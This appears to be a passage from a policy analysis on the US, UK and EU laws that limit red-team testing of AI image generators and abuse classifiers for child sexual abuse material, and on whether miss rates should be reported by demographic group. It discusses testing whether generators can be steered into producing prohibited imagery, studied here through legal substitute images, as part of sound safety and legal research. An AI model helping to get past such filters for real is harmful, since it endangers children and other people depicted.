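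Researchers can learn some things from legal substitutes. Kale and colleagues trained small image generators on 4,000 pictures of people with black hair and no glasses, plus a varying number of people with glasses and other hair colours. With 250 pictures of people with glasses, the generator could be steered into drawing black-haired people in glasses more than a quarter of the time. Like the experiment by Creţu and colleagues with children in glasses, this helps estimate how readily a generator combines concepts it learned separately. It can't measure how often an abuse classifier misses abuse, because such classifiers aren't designed to detect glasses.

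### The United States

Section 2252A of the federal criminal code bans possession of CSAM, including computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from pictures of a real child. It provides a defence for people who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. An auditor who needs about 435 harmful images per group cannot use this defence. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports that federal law does not protect companies or researchers who test whether a model can produce CSAM. Arkansas exempts such testing from its state law, but the exemption doesn't protect testers from federal prosecution.

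According to Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, the constitution protects some generated images as free speech, but not faked pornography of real teenage girls. This gives testers little assurance, because they can't be sure in advance which kind the generator will produce. An AI company can't solve the problem by promising not to sue, because such promises cover civil claims and not criminal charges. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) notes this limit and calls for governments to protect responsible testing for illegal content.

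Two bills in Congress come close to the subject, but neither would protect someone who tests an image generator for CSAM.

- The PROACTIV AI Data Act (S. 2381), sponsored by Senator Cornyn and Senator Kim, concerns the screening of training data. NIST would write voluntary guidance, and companies that followed it in good faith would get legal protection, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse*. The bill had not reached a floor vote by June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2381 (119th) Bill Overview*.
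- The Safe Cloud Storage Act would protect approved cloud companies that store abuse images for the police. It passed its first chamber in May 2026, according to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025).

Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Mithani that Congress should pass a narrow safe harbour, a law that shields responsible testers from prosecution. She repeated the call after the Grok episode, according to Newser. The Justice Department could act sooner by announcing that it will not prosecute people for such tests. It made a similar promise to good-faith security researchers in 2022, but a later administration could withdraw such a promise.

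The uncertainty already affects the people who build classifiers. An engineer at Thorn told Mithani that when a model underperforms, his team has to wait for feedback from partners who are allowed to see the images. Thorn also avoids some tests of image generators because it is unclear which parts of the testing are legally risky.

### The United Kingdom

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) became law on 29 April, according to the law firm DWF's guide, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Section 111, which came into force on 29 June 2026, allows the government to create defences for people it authorises to test whether technology can be used to make prohibited images. Testers have no defence under the section until ministers make regulations and grant them authorisation.

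Without testing, developers can't tell when their safeguards fail, according to a government memorandum published by the UK Parliament. An earlier version of the clause covered only investigations of generators built for child abuse imagery. The final version also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent, as the responsible minister explained (Hanson (2025), *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). AI developers and charities such as the IWF could become authorised testers, according to the government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*.

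The Act also makes it an offence to make, possess or supply an image generator designed to produce child abuse imagery, with a maximum sentence of five years. Making or possessing the images themselves was already illegal. The new offence was not yet in force in late August 2026. The government's factsheet, also titled *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), says the testing power could let organisations possess such generators to study what they can do.

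The scheme's definition of testing limits what testers can learn about unequal protection. It covers technology that might create prohibited images, so an authorised tester could examine a whole image generator, including its filters. It doesn't clearly cover testing an upload-scanning classifier on real abuse images, because that classifier doesn't create images. A platform that wanted such a test would still depend on the police or a hotline.

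Section 111 doesn't mention demographic groups, but it lets ministers attach conditions to an authorisation. A condition could require miss rates to be reported separately by the apparent sex, age and skin tone of the people depicted.

### Does any rule require results by group?

The laws and standards below deal with bias or sexual images, but none clearly requires the maker of an NSFW or abuse classifier to publish miss rates for each demographic group depicted.

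| Rule | Who has to comply | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom's fairness criterion | Services that must check users' ages | Users |
| ISO/IEC 27566-1 | Organisations that adopt it | Users |
| EU AI Act's bias provisions | Providers of high-risk systems | People the system is used on |
| British ban on undressing tools | Makers and suppliers of the tools | Adults depicted |
| Equality Act, rules on services | Businesses and others serving the public | Mainly customers |
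| Equality Act, public sector duty | Public bodies, such as the police | Anyone affected |

Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, expects age checks to be accurate, robust, reliable and fair. Fairness means avoiding or reducing bias and discriminatory outcomes, and services that use AI should make sure it was trained and tested on diverse data. Ofcom sets no maximum gap between groups. ISO/IEC 27566-1, an international standard from 2025, provides a framework for systems that decide whether someone is old enough for a product or service. It is voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires it. Both cover checking the age of a user, such as a sixteen-year-old trying to enter an adult site, but not judging whether a person in an explicit picture is a minor.

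**Detection of new abuse images.** If Parliament approves them, new Ofcom rules will require large platforms to look for previously unseen CSAM in publicly shared content from February 2027, according to *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026). The Online Safety Act requires Ofcom to consider such technology's accuracy, effectiveness and lack of bias before recommending it in a code of practice. That wording is broad enough to cover classifiers that miss abuse images of children from some demographic groups more often than others, but the duty falls on Ofcom, not on the companies that make the classifiers.

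The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Their instructions to customers must also state, where appropriate, how well the system performs for the specific groups it is meant to be used on. This comes closest to requiring results by group, and those groups could include the people shown in pictures. But content moderation is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. It is debatable whether facial age estimation counts as biometric categorisation, which is on the list.

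The Act also allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to find and correct bias. They must first show that other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data afterwards. This makes it easier to label the people in a test set by group, but it doesn't make it legal to hold CSAM.

Since 29 June 2026, Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has banned making or supplying tools for creating fake intimate images of adults, with a maximum sentence of three years. A supplier has a defence if it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool without the depicted person's consent. A court might well reject this defence if the supplier knew that its filter missed twice as many images of darker-skinned women as of lighter-skinned women and did nothing. The Act doesn't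 mention group differences, so this is only a possible reading.

Another part of the Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after the person depicted reports it, which helps only people who know the image exists.

Britain's Equality Act 2010 bans service providers from discriminating against people who want to use their services. This includes indirect discrimination, where a rule that applies to everyone puts one group at a disadvantage without good justification. A woman whose photographs a platform keeps removing is a customer and could try to bring a claim. A claim would be harder for a student whose picture a classmate uploads to an image generator, because she is not the generator's customer. The Act's rules on services protect under-18s from discrimination by race or sex, but not by age.

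Public bodies, unlike private platforms, have a further duty to consider how their work affects equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty when it tried out live facial recognition, because it had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier's wish to keep its data secret did not excuse this failure. By the same reasoning, a British police force that uses an abuse classifier should check whether it misses some children more often than others.

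The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* requires the government to review, by late April 2027, how websites verify the age and consent of people who appear in pornography. Ministers can then make such checks compulsory. Checking documents would avoid the unequal errors of tools that estimate age from appearance, except for AI-generated people and people filmed secretly.

### Should more people be allowed to test?

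Pfefferkorn told Mithani that companies now test "with one hand tied behind their backs", while offenders try whatever they like. Independent testing would also make the public less reliant on what companies choose to disclose. Kale and colleagues looked for public safety documents for 14 widely used image and video generators and found none for five of them. Only OpenAI's two Sora models had documents that discussed CSAM.

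One objection to wider access is that offenders could pose as testers. Pfefferkorn suggests protecting only a company's employees and contractors. That would keep out impostors but also exclude independent researchers, who are more likely than the company to publish an embarrassing gap. The British approach could include these researchers, because the government can check an outside organisation before authorising it.

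Wider access could also harm the people in real abuse images, since every new copy may leak and every new viewer intrudes on them again. Kale and colleagues accept that testing access needs strict rules against misuse and leaks, and they advise AI companies to consult survivors about handling training data. For classifier tests, keeping the images inside a police or hotline facility addresses much of this concern. Tests of image generators are harder to defend because a generator trained on pictures of a known victim could produce new images of her. Testers may also suffer trauma. Automated scoring would spare them some of it, but it can hide gaps in protection between demographic groups.

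Privacy advocates have mostly objected to scanning people's messages, not to testing. According to Techdirt (2025), for example, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Internet Society oppose the STOP CSAM Act, another American bill, because they believe it threatens strong encryption. Testing on a fixed collection of images doesn't require reading anyone's messages. But a good result could strengthen the case for scanning, and equal miss rates would not satisfy someone who thinks private messages should never be scanned.

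Others worry that legal protection would reward careless companies. Mithani reports that some people in Washington see a safe harbour as a favour to big technology companies. CCDH's *Congress Has a Chance to Get Kids’ Online Safety Right* argues that liability for harmful products encourages stronger testing. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* supports changing the law but expresses doubt that xAI wants a much safer model.

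A narrow law can meet part of this concern by protecting testing while leaving the company liable for the product it releases. The two can reinforce each other, because a company that is liable for failures and can legally test for them has good reason to do so. Under German law, providers may be criminally liable for abuse images that users generate, even if their terms forbid such images, and *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) recommends testing as one way to reduce that risk.

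Neither liability nor access guarantees that anyone will compare groups. A company could use a safe harbour to measure only an overall miss rate. To learn whether some children get less protection, lawmakers would have to require results by group as a condition of the safe harbour. Testers could give the detailed results to a regulator in confidence and publish only totals, so that offenders learn less about the filter's weaknesses.
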